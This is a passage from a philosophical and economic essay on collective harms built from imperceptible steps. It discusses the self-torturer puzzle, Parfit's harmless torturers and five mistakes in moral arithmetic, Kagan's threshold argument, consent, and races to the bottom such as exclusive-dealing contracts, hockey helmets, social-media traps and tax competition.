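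In each of these cases, a judgement about one act doesn't settle what to do about a law that permits many. Basu makes the same point about torture. The columnist Charles Krauthammer had argued for legalising it in limited circumstances, using the example of a terrorist who has planted a bomb that will kill a million people. Basu replies that someone who would approve of torture in that case still needs a further argument for legalising it, because a law covers a whole class of situations.

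### The self-torturer

The large numbers argument involves many people, but one person acting alone can get into similar trouble, even with no one to coordinate with. Basu mentions the economist Thomas Schelling, who thought that people sometimes need rules for themselves, such as a limit of four drinks, because a tiny bit more can always seem desirable even when many tiny bits more are not.

The philosopher Warren Quinn sharpened the problem in 1990 with *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (reprinted 1994). A man agrees to wear a medical device that passes an electric current through his body. The dial goes from 0 (off) to 1,000 in 1,000 steps, each too small for him to feel. At the start of each week he may try any settings he likes. The dial then returns to where it was, and he chooses whether to stay there or move up one setting for $10,000. He can never move down. If he reaches 1,000 he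 will have $10 million, but he will be in so much pain that he would gladly give it all back to return to 0.

Most of the usual explanations for a bad outcome don't apply here. No outsider is involved, nobody pressures him, and he can feel in advance what the high settings are like. He fully controls every step and agrees to each one, yet at the end he wishes he had never started.

He prefers setting 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on up to 1,000, but he prefers 0 to 1,000, so his preferences form a circle. This departs more seriously from the standard theory than Basu's game does. Basu's players have transitive strict preferences, so any of them who preferred every setting to the one below would have to prefer 1,000 to 0. Basu suggests that his algebra might formalise Schelling's point about drinking, but it can't if the drinker strictly prefers each extra sip. In Basu's game a different person gains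 at each step, so no player needs to have circular preferences.

One solution is to deny that neighbouring settings are equally painful, as Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy do in *Self torture and group beneficence* (1997). Tenenbaum and Raffman explain the argument in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*. Suppose the man tries the settings many times in different orders and describes each as, say, "slightly painful" or "moderately painful". He might call one setting moderately painful 3.7% of the time and the next one 4% of the time. Some neighbouring settings must differ in this way, or the first and last would get the same descriptions. If he cares about pain, he should take the difference as evidence that the higher setting hurts a little more, and at some point the extra pain will not be worth the money.

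Budolfson (2024), in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*, puts the defence in terms of diminishing returns. Each extra $10,000 is worth less to the man than the last, while the pain keeps rising. Suppose each setting adds 1 unit of pain and the *n*th payment is worth 100/*n* units to him. The first payment is worth 100, the tenth is worth 10, and the hundredth is worth 1, the same as the pain added at that setting. He does best by stopping at about setting 100, where he is roughly 419 units better off than at the start. Each later step is a small loss. He falls back to his starting level at about setting 715, after more than 600 losing moves, and reaches −251 at setting 1,000. This is the transitivity proof in reverse. If he can place all the settings on a single scale and the last is worse than the first, at least one step must have been a mistake.

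Tenenbaum and Raffman don't think this settles the matter. The man may care only about how he feels now, and the fact that he would describe the settings differently on other occasions doesn't show that he feels a difference now. They also imagine Barry, whose chronic back pain is already as bad as one of the higher settings. Scientists offer him $100,000 for a single injection that will worsen the pain by an amount he can't detect. Refusing would seem absurd. But if Arntzenius and McCarthy are right, and Barry's pain is already past the point where another step is worthwhile, he should turn down the money even though no further injections will follow.

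Budolfson sharpens the difficulty with a case in which a technician puts someone at exactly the best setting, tells them so, and offers them $10,000 to take one more step, with no further offers to come. Many people would still be inclined to take the money. A defender of the standard theory can reply that this would be a small mistake, and that people are bad at giving weight to small amounts of pain when offered a large sum. That reply seems reasonable, but it requires the defender to say that the person loses overall from a change whose only drawback they can't feel.

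Tenenbaum and Raffman's solution starts from what they call vague projects, which have no definite point of success or failure. Someone writing a book could always read one more newspaper article without failing to finish it, but if she always did so there would be no book. Rationality requires her to write enough and permits her to put the paper down even when she would rather go on reading, but it doesn't determine when she should do so. In the same way, the self-torturer has the projects of making money and living without too much pain, and he must stop at a setting that serves both. It would be irrational for him to go all the way to 1,000, even if no single turn of the dial was irrational.

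This view also explains why he needn't stick to a plan. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued that someone who decides in advance to stop at, say, setting 25 should do so, because if he abandons that decision he can expect to keep going to the last setting. Tenenbaum and Raffman ask what would be wrong with stopping at 26 instead, if that setting is also tolerable and he prefers it. He has good reason to stop before the last setting because he knows it is unacceptable, whether or not he chose a stopping point in advance.

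In *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites* (2016), Elson suspects that the puzzle may be a version of the ancient paradox of the heap. Adding one grain of sand never seems to turn a pile into a heap, so it seems that no number of grains can. This reasoning is wrong, although philosophers disagree about where it fails. If "one more setting never makes the pain too much" goes wrong in the same way, it gives no special reason to revise the theory of rational choice. Elson argues that Tenenbaum and Raffman fail to show that the self-torturer's case is different.

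In *The real puzzle of the self-torturer*, Andreou (2015) thinks that people usually misdescribe the problem when they say that a series of rational choices leaves the self-torturer with something he likes less than what he started with. In *Choosing Well* (2023), she accepts that his circular preferences can be rational. Whichever setting he ends up with, he will like another one more, so he can't be expected to avoid that. But he can also sort the settings into categories, such as terrible and fantastic, whose ranking isn't circular. He is irrational if he ends up with a terrible option when fantastic ones were available. To avoid this, he has to stop at a setting even though he would prefer the next one.

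Budolfson asks why it is rational to prefer the next setting, especially for someone who knows it will leave him worse off. One possible answer is that a large gain should always outweigh a loss too small to matter. But that principle would justify every step on the way to agony, so Andreou needs her categories to limit it. Budolfson's practical advice is simpler. The man should keep going until he can tell he has passed the best point, and then stop. He would end up with slightly more pain than he should have accepted, but far below setting 1,000.

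The advice works because one man controls the dial, whereas the five workers could follow it only as a group. After two signatures, three of them could tell that things had gone too far, but none could stop another from signing. A government is in a better position than the workers. The University of Reading's *Why long term climate choices are hard to make* (2026) uses the self-torturer to explain why climate policies look bad when people judge them one at a time. A slightly higher British tax on flights could put some people out of work while making almost no difference to the climate, and the same is true of many other measures. A country that rejected each one for that reason would make the self-torturer's mistake.

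### Whether the unnoticed losses were real all along

Someone who takes the five workers' numbers at face value can object that even the first signature did harm. It gave the signer 1.5 and took 0.9 from each of the other four, a loss of 3.6. Each of the five signatures therefore reduced the group's total welfare by 2.1, and together they reduced it by 10.5. On this view, the workers mistook each signature for a Pareto improvement because each of them had overlooked a small externality.

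The objection seems right for this example. If each signature lowers everyone else's pay by $9 a month, the others may never notice, but they still lose the money. If the losses are real, the state could require each signer to compensate the others instead of banning the contract. A worker who had to pay 3.6 to gain 1.5 would not sign. This remedy depends on each signature doing some harm, since otherwise there would be nothing to compensate.

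Basu resists calling this an ordinary externality, arguing that one contract by itself has no effect on other workers. But he also considers letting officials rely on what he calls subliminal preferences, which are transitive preferences that might lie beneath the ones a person is aware of. They match her conscious preferences wherever she strictly prefers one thing to another. On any such preferences, all three players in his second game still prefer (0,0,0) to (1,1,1). By the transitivity proof, at least one of the steps between them must then have harmed somebody, so an official who adopts this solution has accepted the objection. She would have to tell a worker who sincerely reports no loss that he has suffered one, and Basu recognises that overruling people's own account of what they prefer is a drawback.

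Pain is a harder case than pay because there is no independent record of it, as a bank statement is for pay. If the self-torturer cares only about how each moment feels, and two settings feel the same to him, it is unclear what the extra pain at the higher setting consists of. Arntzenius and McCarthy could reply that the different descriptions he gives over many trials are evidence of a real difference, much as repeated weighing can reveal a difference too small for one reading. Someone who rejects this reply has to explain how a thousand differences of zero can add up to agony. Kagan (2011) discusses acts that do harm when enough people perform them, and is careful to say only that each one *seems* to make no difference.

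People's agreement at each step can't show that the steps are harmless, and the objection that every unnoticed loss is real strengthens this point. If the first worker had asked the other four for permission, they would have said yes, because they would have noticed no loss. They would also have agreed to the second signature if they had compared it only with the first. To find the loss, somebody has to remember how things stood at the start or keep accounts detailed enough to record what people can't feel. The Lehigh Valley Railroad's managers had such accounts, and each unsold ticket added its price to the loss.

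## Parfit on small and unnoticed contributions to a large harm

Even if the five workers' unnoticed losses were real, it isn't obvious that any one worker did wrong by signing, since each signature harmed each of the others too little for them to notice. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) argued that people misjudge such acts because they get the arithmetic wrong, and he described five mistakes they make.

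### Five mistakes in moral arithmetic

One mistake is to credit each person with a share of the total. Suppose floodwater has trapped a hundred miners, and the weight of four people on a platform would raise the lift and save them all. Four volunteers are ready, and a fifth person could either join them or save ten other people elsewhere on her own. If she counts shares, joining saves a fifth of the miners, or twenty people, so she joins. But the four would have saved the miners without her, so her joining saves no one and the ten others die. Now suppose that only four people can reach the platform, and she is one of them but could instead save fifty people elsewhere. Her share of the miners is twenty-five, so she leaves, and all hundred miners die. Parfit says she should instead compare what happens if she acts with what happens if she doesn't.

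Comparing what happened with what would have happened without a particular act gives an odd answer when two people shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him. If either had held his fire, the man would still have died, so neither made him worse off. Someone who looks only at single acts must conclude that neither did wrong. Parfit thought this absurd, and considered it a mistake to ignore the combined effects of a set of acts. In 1984 he held that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if the act itself harms no one. He included only the smallest group of people who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. This excludes Fred Astaire, for example, even though the victim would also have lived if Astaire and both gunmen had all acted differently.

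People also ignore very small chances. Parfit cites an estimate that a voter in a large marginal state has a one in a hundred million chance of deciding an American presidential election. The country then had about two hundred million people, so the expected benefit of a vote for the better candidate is twice what that candidate's victory would bring the average American. A voter who cares about everyone should therefore vote if that average benefit is more than half the burden of voting. Similarly, an engineer shouldn't ignore a one-in-a-million daily chance that a component will fail and cause a catastrophe, if there are many reactors and each has many such components.

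Small effects on many people are easy to dismiss. In Parfit's example, a commuter who drives instead of taking the bus saves some time but delays a thousand others by two seconds each. Nobody minds two seconds, but the delays add up to more than half an hour. If most people drive, everyone sits in traffic every day.

The remaining mistake is to ignore effects that nobody could notice. In Parfit's example, a thousand wounded men lie in a desert, in pain from thirst. A thousand people each have a pint of water, which they can pour into a cart that will be driven to the men and shared equally among them. Each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint. Parfit supposes that once the cart holds a hundred pints, no man could notice the effect of one more. Anyone who thinks unnoticeable effects never matter must say that the other nine hundred people have no reason to add their water, although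 their water together would raise each man's share from a tenth of a pint to a whole pint.

### A thousand torturers

Ignoring unnoticeable effects would also excuse torture. In what Parfit calls the Bad Old Days, a thousand torturers had a thousand victims, one each. Every day each torturer turned a switch a thousand times. No single turn made a noticeable difference, but by the end the victim was in severe pain. Then the torturers changed their method. Each pressed one button, which turned the switch once on all thousand victims' machines. Each victim's switch was still turned a thousand times, so every victim suffered as much as before, but no torturer made any victim noticeably worse off.

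Parfit thought that each Harmless Torturer acts as wrongly as he did in the Bad Old Days, and offered two explanations. If pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice, each torturer adds a thousandth of a severe pain to each of a thousand people, which is as much pain in total as he used to inflict on one person. Parfit believed it can, because someone can mind her pain slightly more without noticing. A reader who disagrees can instead say that each torturer acts wrongly because he belongs to a group that together inflicts great suffering.

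In 1984 Parfit preferred to condemn the torturers for what they do together, because of a case in which only one torturer comes to work. The victims already have fairly severe pain from natural causes that day. The torturer presses the button once, and no victim notices. Parfit was inclined to think this wrong, but many people disagreed. Anyone who excuses the lone torturer can't condemn torturers in a group for the effects of their single acts, since those effects are the same.

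### Why Parfit withdrew the appeal to groups

Four years later Parfit changed his mind. In *What We Together Do* (1988), an unfinished draft, he wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that we never need to appeal to the effects of what people do together.

Part of his reason was that he had confused what would actually be best with what a person ought to do given what she has reason to believe. He illustrates the difference with another flooded mine. Ten men are all in either shaft A or shaft B, with equal probability. Closing the first gate saves all ten if they are in A but none if they are in B, and closing the second does the reverse. Closing the third saves nine wherever they are. The rescuer should close the third gate, even though she knows that one of the others would save one more life.

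Parfit argued that when we decide whom to blame, we should ask what each person had reason to believe. If neither gunman knew about the other, each expected to kill the man, so each acted wrongly. If they planned it together, each acted wrongly in agreeing, because he made it likely that the other would shoot. If they never conspired but each was certain that the other would fire, the consequences give neither a reason to hold back, and Parfit falls back on their motives. I find that a weak answer to a killing, but people can rarely be so certain outside firing squads.

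Parfit also became more confident about the lone torturer. Suppose a torturer offers his innocent nephew a turn on the machines, which are already half primed. The uncle says lightning primed them, but other torturers may have done it. Parfit couldn't see how the cause could matter morally, since the victims feel the same either way and the nephew's press adds the same amount. If it is wrong to press after other torturers, it is also wrong to press after lightning, so the wrongness must come from the press itself.

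Groups also turned out to be hard to define. Parfit's draft only outlines this argument, but the idea is that to decide who belongs to the group that causes a harm, we have to leave out people whose acts have no effect. To do that, we need to know what each act does, and the appeal to the group was supposed to make that unnecessary. Nefsky writes in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm* that Parfit had already admitted in 1986 that his principles about groups excluded the acts they were supposed to cover.

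Parfit still saw a practical use for thinking about groups, because it is hard to feel that a tiny addition to everyone's smog is a serious wrong. He thought it was even better to imagine the same total harm falling on one person. A driver who doesn't repair her car's exhaust filter should imagine making a single neighbour breathe all the pollution she causes. In Parfit's view the two acts are equally wrong, but people who would spread the pollution might refuse to inflict it all on one person, and may deserve less blame for that reason.

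So Parfit's verdict on the torturers didn't change, but it now depended entirely on each press doing some harm.

### Kagan's argument that some step must matter

Kagan (2011) defends the same verdict in *Do I Make a Difference?* without appealing to unnoticed pain, which he finds hard to believe in. He argues that some of the presses must change how the victim feels.

Suppose a thousand people each control one switch on a machine connected to a single victim. The victim says that he isn't in pain when no switches are on, and that he is in agony when all thousand are. As Arntzenius and McCarthy argued about the self-torturer, his answers must change somewhere in between, and Kagan thinks the feeling changes where the answers do. The change may be slight. The victim might report mild discomfort eleven times in a hundred instead of ten. Or he might be unable to tell 66 switches from 67 when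 he compares them, yet find that 66 feels the same as no current and 67 doesn't.

A torturer who doesn't know which switches matter then has to consider the chance that a given switch does. Suppose 1,000 switches together cause 1,000 units of agony, in twenty jumps of 50. Each switch has a 20 in 1,000 chance of causing 50 units, so the expected harm of flipping it is 1 unit, the same as if every switch added an equal amount.

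Kagan applies this reasoning to shopping. A butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. Most customers change nothing by buying one, but each has a 1 in 25 chance of causing an order for 25 more, so the expected number of chickens she causes to suffer is one. This is true for a crate of any size *T*, since (1/*T*) × *T* = 1. If a chicken's suffering outweighs the customer's pleasure in eating it, as Kagan assumes, she shouldn't buy it.

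Kagan points out that whether a purchase makes a difference depends on the day's total, not on who buys the 25th chicken. If customers buy 67 chickens, the butcher orders two crates of 25, as he would have at 66, so no single purchase made a difference, not even the 50th. If they buy exactly 75, any one of the 75 customers could have kept the butcher from ordering a third crate by staying away. Kagan accepts that a customer who somehow knew that the others would buy exactly 66 could buy one herself without doing any harm.

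### Nefsky and Budolfson on the missing difference

In 2011 Nefsky disputed Kagan's claim that all such cases contain a threshold, and she has since warned that writers on the subject tend to confuse what is perceptible with what matters morally. The victim's eleventh report of discomfort shows why one might worry, since he may feel slightly worse, or "discomfort" may be a vague word that people near its edge apply somewhat at random. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell answers, in *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), that either many contributions each do a little harm or a few do a lot, and that the expected harm is about the same either way. I think this is right wherever the harm can be measured on a single scale, because the steps must then add up to the total. Nefsky's objection has more force against people who, like some of the self-torturer's defenders, deny that pain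 has such a scale.

If a single act really makes no difference, the unfairness of leaving the work to others doesn't seem to be a reason to do it. Nefsky gives the example of a man called Small, who is as weak as a two-year-old and whose friends are pushing a car uphill. His pushing would neither speed up the car nor make their work easier, so he wouldn't be doing any of the work, and it seems pointless to tell him to push out of fairness. Likewise, if a pint of water does nothing to relieve the men's thirst, pouring it into the cart isn't doing one's fair share.

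She finds the same difficulty in Christopher Kutz's proposal that people are accountable for what they intentionally take part in. Someone who turns the torturers' dial for $50, convinced that it makes no difference, may not intend to take part in torture. Budolfson objects in *The Inefficacy Objection to Deontology* that a simple ban on complicity would forbid too much. Oil companies often violate people's rights, and almost everything in the shops is transported using oil, so we could hardly buy anything.

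Nefsky's own solution is that an act can help without making a difference. As she explains in *Featured Philosop-her* (2016), some causal contributions make progress towards an outcome and others are superfluous. A pint poured into a half-empty cart helps, because the men may otherwise stay thirsty partly for lack of water. In Parfit's variant, the cart is already full, so an extra pint doesn't help and only makes it overflow.

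This fits how people usually talk about helping, but it is less clear what reason it gives anyone to act. If the men will feel exactly the same with or without my pint, and I am thirsty too, why shouldn't I drink it? In *What is the point of helping?*, Fanciullo argues that Nefsky's account gives the wrong results in some cases, and that if we do have a reason to act when we can't make a difference, it isn't the one she identifies.

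Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, challenges Kagan's arithmetic in a different way. He grants that there are thresholds but denies that we are usually ignorant of where they are. In his example, Richard sells paper T-shirts. He prints 20,000 at the start of each month, always sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and sells the rest to a neighbour as stove fuel. If he sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 the next. By Kagan's reasoning, a customer who buys one shirt should expect to cause about one more to be printed. But a customer who knows Richard's sales history can see that there is almost no chance that she will be buyer number 18,001, so she should expect to cause almost none.

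Budolfson thinks real supply chains work like this. Shops and wholesalers reliably have some meat left over, and ranchers decide how many cattle to raise mainly by looking at their land, finances and the price of feed. The reliability of this slack matters, not its amount.

But Richard is unusual in printing the same number however many he sells. A shop that stocks 10% more than it sold last month also has slack, but the slack changes with sales, so one purchase may again matter. Whether Kagan's estimate holds for chickens therefore depends on how businesses in the chicken trade set their orders, which no general argument can establish.

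Chappell adds, in *When Is Inefficacy Objectionable* (2020), that if slack excuses each person who might change her behaviour, it also excuses all of them together. If a thousand extra customers bought T-shirts, Richard would still print 20,000, so the thousand would have no more effect than one. For people willing to change, this answers the charge that they each do right but jointly do wrong. It doesn't cover everyone whose choices add up to the result. The travellers of Ithaca were in a similar position to Richard's customers, since no single ticket could have kept the trains running but all the travellers together might have.

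Cases like that give philosophers a reason to keep appealing to groups. In *Doing Wrong with Others*, Baum (2025) defends what he calls multi-agent consequentialism as a solution. The usual theory instead judges each act by whether some alternative would have had better consequences. Parfit could not say which people belong to the group or what each of them ought to do when the others won't cooperate, and anyone who takes the group approach has to answer both questions.

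### When the contributors are also the victims

Parfit's torturers hurt people who never agreed to it, but in the cases that matter for consent, people mostly hurt each other. He also imagines fishermen on a large lake who each take as many fish as they can. Each catches a few more fish for himself and lowers the total catch by much more, but the loss is shared among so many that no other fisherman is much affected. After a few seasons of this, they can't feed their children.

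Suppose the thousand torturers wire themselves to the thousand machines. Each press of a button gives the person pressing it 10 units of benefit and takes an unnoticeable 0.1 units from everyone, including that person. Whatever the others do, each person gains 9.9 units by pressing, while the other 999 people lose 99.9 in total. If they all press, each gains 10 units and loses 100, ending up 90 units worse off than if nobody had pressed.

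Self-interest gives nobody a reason to refuse to press. Parfit points out that although the group is hurting itself, nobody in it acts against her own interests by doing what is better for her whatever the others do. Someone who cares about the others does have a reason to refuse, because 99.9 is far more than 9.9. It doesn't matter much whether every press hurts a little or a few presses hurt a lot, as long as she can't tell which. She would no longer have this reason if she knew that the machines had already reached their maximum, so that her press would add nothing.

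Parfit also describes how self-interested people could escape if they keep their promises. Each promises not to press on condition that everyone else promises the same. Anyone who refuses prevents an agreement that would have left her 90 better off, so each has a motive to join. However, it would be hard to get all of a thousand people to agree.

Whether their consent removes their complaints depends on what they consented to. Pressing a button doesn't permit anyone else to press theirs, any more than overfishing permits the neighbours to overfish. The others can reply that the complainer did the same. If they compensated each other in money, each would owe the rest 99.9 and be owed 99.9, so nobody would have to pay, but everyone would still be 90 worse off. A person who never pressed is in a stronger position to complain to all the others, because she has lost 99.9, gained nothing and owes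 nothing.

Now suppose everyone gives express permission for each press separately. Each person signs 999 forms, and each form allows one named person to add an amount of pain too small to notice. Like the blood donor's ten forms, none of these mentions severe pain.

Parfit's change of mind affects whether anyone can complain. On his 1984 view, a press can be wrong because it belongs to a set of presses that together cause severe pain. The forms permitted single presses but not the set, so each person can still complain about everyone who knew what they were taking part in. On his 1988 view, a press is wrong only because of the harm it does by itself, and each of the 999 people who bear that harm has agreed to her part of it. If those permissions are valid, nobody seems to have a complaint against anybody.

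One can question whether these consents are valid. If unnoticed pain is real, a form that says the press will do no harm misleads the person who signs it. But an accurate form could say that the press will make her pain very slightly worse and that 998 other people are asking for the same permission. Someone who signs all the forms after reading that may have been careless, but I don't see how she could blame any one of the people who relied on her signature.

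Even if consent leaves the victim with no complaint, it doesn't make it all right to press the button. Suppose a man tells each of his thousand friends to help themselves to a dollar from his savings. When the money has gone, he can't accuse any of them of theft, but the last few had good reason to leave it where it was. Parfit thought it suited small communities to believe that nobody has done harm unless someone has grounds for complaint, but that people whose acts affect thousands of strangers should give up this belief. If he is right, consent can remove every complaint without weakening the reason not to press.

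The people in the machines also have a power that the Ithaca travellers lacked. Every button works on every machine, so if each person has a right not to receive a shock without her permission, nobody may press if even one person refuses. She has little reason to refuse a single press, because she would deprive someone of 10 to save herself 0.1, but she would immediately refuse all thousand if asked about them together. Parfit remarks in *What We Could Rationally Will* (2002) that most of us would vote for everyone to be coerced into paying taxes. For the same reason, all thousand people would vote to lock the buttons, even though the lock would stop each of them from gaining 9.9 by doing harm that nobody else would feel.

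## Races to the bottom

In a race to the bottom, each competitor gains by lowering a standard, but all of them lose when they all lower it. Competing firms often do each other visible harm without needing anyone's permission, unlike the thousand people who wired themselves to the torturers' machines, who did each other harm too small to notice and could each have stopped it by withholding permission.

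### Ten firms and an inspection

Suppose ten firms in one trade each pay for a safety inspection that no law requires. A firm that drops it saves 3. Customers can't easily tell one firm's goods from another's, so they trust the whole trade a little less, which costs every firm 1, including the one that dropped the inspection. That firm gains 3 − 1 = 2, whatever the others do. If all ten drop it, each saves 3 but loses 10, leaving it 7 worse off than if all had kept the inspection.

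| Firms that have dropped the inspection | Each firm that has dropped it | Each firm that has kept it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | −2 |
| 3 | 0 | −3 |
| 4 | −1 | −4 |
| 9 | −6 | −9 |
| 10 | −7 | – |

The first firm to drop the inspection moves from 0 to 2. By the time the fourth firm decides, the first three have cost it 3, so dropping the inspection moves it from −3 to −1. That is better than keeping the inspection, but worse than the 0 it had before any firm dropped it. The tenth firm moves from −9 to −7. Each firm takes the better of its two options, but none ever gets to choose between 0 and −7, so their ten free decisions don't show that they preferred a trade without inspections.

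None of these steps is a Pareto improvement, since each one takes 1 from nine other firms. More generally, suppose dropping the inspection saves a firm *s* and costs each of the *n* firms, including itself, *c*. A firm gains by dropping the inspection when *s* is more than *c*, but if every firm does so, they all lose when *s* is less than *n* × *c*. With ten firms and a cost of 1, any saving between 1 and 10 produces a race. A firm with no competitors would bear the whole cost itself, so it would drop the inspection only if the saving was larger than that cost.

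Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, treats this pattern as a prisoner's dilemma with many players. He asks how many must hold out together to be better off than if nobody did. In this trade the number is four. If four firms keep the inspection and six drop it, the four each get −6, which is better than the −7 each would get if all ten dropped it. But the six each get −3, and any of the four could gain 2 by dropping the inspection too, so the group will not last unless something binds its members.

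### Contracts that play buyers off against each other

Each of the ten firms at least saves some money by joining in. Buyers can end up worse off by signing contracts that give them almost nothing, if a seller approaches them in the right way.

Some sellers ask their customers to promise not to buy from anyone else. Critics suspect these contracts exist to keep rivals out. In the 1950s Aaron Director and Edward Levi, of the University of Chicago, replied that keeping rivals out this way would cost the seller too much. A monopolist's high price costs buyers more than it earns the seller, because buyers also lose the benefit of the purchases they no longer make. A buyer who understood this would demand more to sign than the monopoly was worth to the seller. So if buyers sign, the contract must have some other advantage for both sides.

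In *Naked Exclusion* (1991), Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley showed that the reply can fail when a rival needs more than one customer to cover its costs. Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston revised their model in 2000. Three buyers are enough to show how the model works, and Collard-Wexler solves a version with slightly larger numbers than the ones used here in *Exclusive Dealing* (2016).

The three buyers are Ada, Ben and Cleo. A cheaper rival will enter the market if at least two of them are free to buy from it. If the rival stays out, each buyer loses 9 and the seller earns 7 from each. The seller visits Ada, then Ben, then Cleo, and each knows what the earlier ones decided. With only one buyer, the seller would have to pay 9 to earn 7, and Director and Levi would be right. With three, it helps to work backwards from the last visit.

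- **Cleo.** If Ada and Ben have both signed, the rival will stay out whatever Cleo does, so she signs for a cent. If only one of them has signed, her own signature decides the matter and she asks for 9. The seller pays, because keeping the rival out earns 7 from each of the two buyers who haven't yet signed.
- **Ben.** If Ada has signed, Ben knows that his refusal would only make the seller buy Cleo's signature for 9. The rival stays out either way, so he signs for a cent. If Ada has refused, Ben could bring the rival in by refusing too, so he asks for 9, and Cleo will then do the same. The seller pays them both, since 18 is less than the 21 to be earned from three buyers.
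- **Ada.** She can work all this out. If she refuses, the seller will pay Ben and Cleo, the rival will stay out, and she will lose 9 anyway. So she signs for a cent.

Ben and Cleo then also sign for a cent each. The buyers have lost 27 between them, and the seller has gained 21 for three cents. Refusing would have cost Ada one cent and earned Ben and Cleo 9 each, so even slight concern for them would have given her a reason to refuse.

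Each buyer's refusal is useless because the seller is willing to pay 18, though it never has to. If the seller earned only 5 from each buyer, 18 would be more than its total profit of 15, and Ada could bring the rival in by refusing. She would then get 9 for signing, while Ben and Cleo would still sign for a cent, even though all three lose the same amount from the monopoly. The price of a signature depends on whether refusing would have changed anything, as it did for the users in Acemoglu and colleagues' data market.

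A seller can get the signatures it needs even when compensating every signer in full would cost more than the plan earns. In an example from Rasmusen and colleagues, there are 100 customers and the seller needs 90 signatures. Each customer loses 14 and the seller earns 10 from each, so full compensation would cost 1,260 to secure a profit of 1,000. But a seller who already had 70 signatures would pay 14 each for the last 20, spending 280 to earn another 300 from the 30 remaining customers. Those customers therefore can't stop the plan by refusing one at a time. Once the earlier customers see this, they have no reason to hold out either, and everyone signs without compensation. If the seller instead makes all 100 offers at once, each customer signs if she thinks the others will and refuses if she thinks they won't.

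Rasmusen and colleagues thought the scheme would probably fail if customers could easily talk to each other. Laboratory experiments partly support them. Landeo and Spier (2009), in *Naked Exclusion*, found that communication made exclusion less likely when the seller had to make every buyer the same offer. A seller who could make different offers was more likely to succeed, even when the buyers could talk to each other. *Naked Exclusion in the Lab* (2014) reports that sellers shut out the rival significantly more often when they approached buyers one at a time rather than all at once.

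There is much less evidence from real markets, as Collard-Wexler points out. Many exclusive contracts have ordinary business purposes, and the model covers only those that have none. It shows that a buyer can sign without gaining anything, but not how often sellers get buyers to do so.

### Hockey helmets

Schelling's 1973 paper opens with a brain injury that Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins suffered when he was hit with a hockey stick. *Newsweek* asked why professional players still skated without helmets. One player said that it was foolish not to wear one, but that he didn't "because the other guys don't". He added that if the league made helmets compulsory, everyone would wear them and nobody would mind. Green's teammate Don Awrey announced that he would start wearing one whatever anybody said. Schelling noted that Awrey still played without one, as anyone who watched the Bruins on television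 knew.

A columnist in the Taipei Times (2005) writes that hockey players left to themselves always skate without helmets, but almost always vote for a helmet rule in secret ballots. If so, the players are in the same position as the ten firms. A player who believes that a helmet slows him down gains an edge by taking it off. Once every player has done so, the edge is gone and they are all playing without head protection.

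The players had other reasons for not wearing helmets, and not all of them fit this pattern. Bobby Hull of Chicago cited vanity, and others feared ridicule. Schelling points out that a rule changes what wearing a helmet means. A man who chooses to wear one may look timid, but nobody thinks a baseball player timid for wearing the batting helmet his league requires. So a player might sincerely refuse to wear a helmet all season and sincerely vote for a rule requiring one. Neither choice is a mistake, because being the only player in a helmet is different to him from wearing one when everyone must.

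### What students would pay for everyone to leave TikTok

A player gives up nothing by making a remark to a reporter. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that used real money to measure what people would give up for a collective exit from social media. More than 1,000 American college students took part. The researchers first asked users of TikTok or Instagram how much they would need to be paid to turn off their account for four weeks while everyone else carried on. The researchers would later draw an amount at random and offer it only to people whose answers implied that they would accept it. A student who exaggerated therefore risked missing a payment she would have accepted.

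They then asked the same question on the understanding that the other participants at the student's university would also get an offer to leave. Finally, they asked what students would pay, or need in payment, for all the participants at their university to switch off together. *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues' account of the experiment from 2026, gives these averages for four weeks:

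| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Users want, to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Users want, to leave when others also get an offer | $39 | $37 |
| Users would pay, for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Users and non-users together would pay, for everyone to leave | $43 | $9 |

On average, TikTok users want $55 to give up the app for four weeks if they leave alone, but would pay $24 if everyone leaves with them, a difference of $79. The $55 overstates how much TikTok benefits them, because part of it compensates them for being left out while others stay. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which people use a product that they would prefer did not exist. When they asked users who wanted a collective exit why they stayed, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok gave fear of missing out as their main reason. Hardly anyone wished that the map apps used as a comparison did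 not exist.

Unlike the ten firms, the students don't all want the same thing. About 60% of TikTok users put a negative value on having the platform on campus, compared with 46% of Instagram users. The average Instagram user would still pay $6 to be rid of Instagram, because those who wanted it gone felt more strongly. Its users might have voted to keep it, although switching it off had the higher total monetary value. A collective exit from either platform would not be a Pareto improvement unless the people who wanted to leave compensated the rest.

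The answers also depended on the question. Only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer to live in a world without TikTok, far fewer than the 60% who wanted it gone from campus for a month. Perhaps a month's break shared with people you know is easier to want than a permanent loss. People may also expect to move to other apps together. In a later experiment, *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) found that people valued other social apps more if a ban removed everyone from TikTok than if only they left. All the participants in the first experiment were students, who may care more than older people about what their peers are doing. That experiment is good evidence that people can freely use something every day and still wish it away, but weaker evidence that most social media users feel this way.

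### Tax competition between governments

Governments can also race to the bottom. Suppose two countries each tax 100 in company profits at 28%, so each collects 28. One cuts its rate to 25%, which draws 20 in profits from the other, and it now collects 25% of 120, or 30. The other collects 28% of 80, or 22.4. If it matches the cut, the profits return and each country collects 25. Each government raised its own revenue by cutting its rate, but both end up collecting 3 less than at the start.

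The average headline corporate tax rate fell from 28.0% in 2000 to 21.5% in 2019, according to the OECD's *Corporate Tax Statistics 2026* (2026). It has since levelled off, at 21.2% in both 2020 and 2026.

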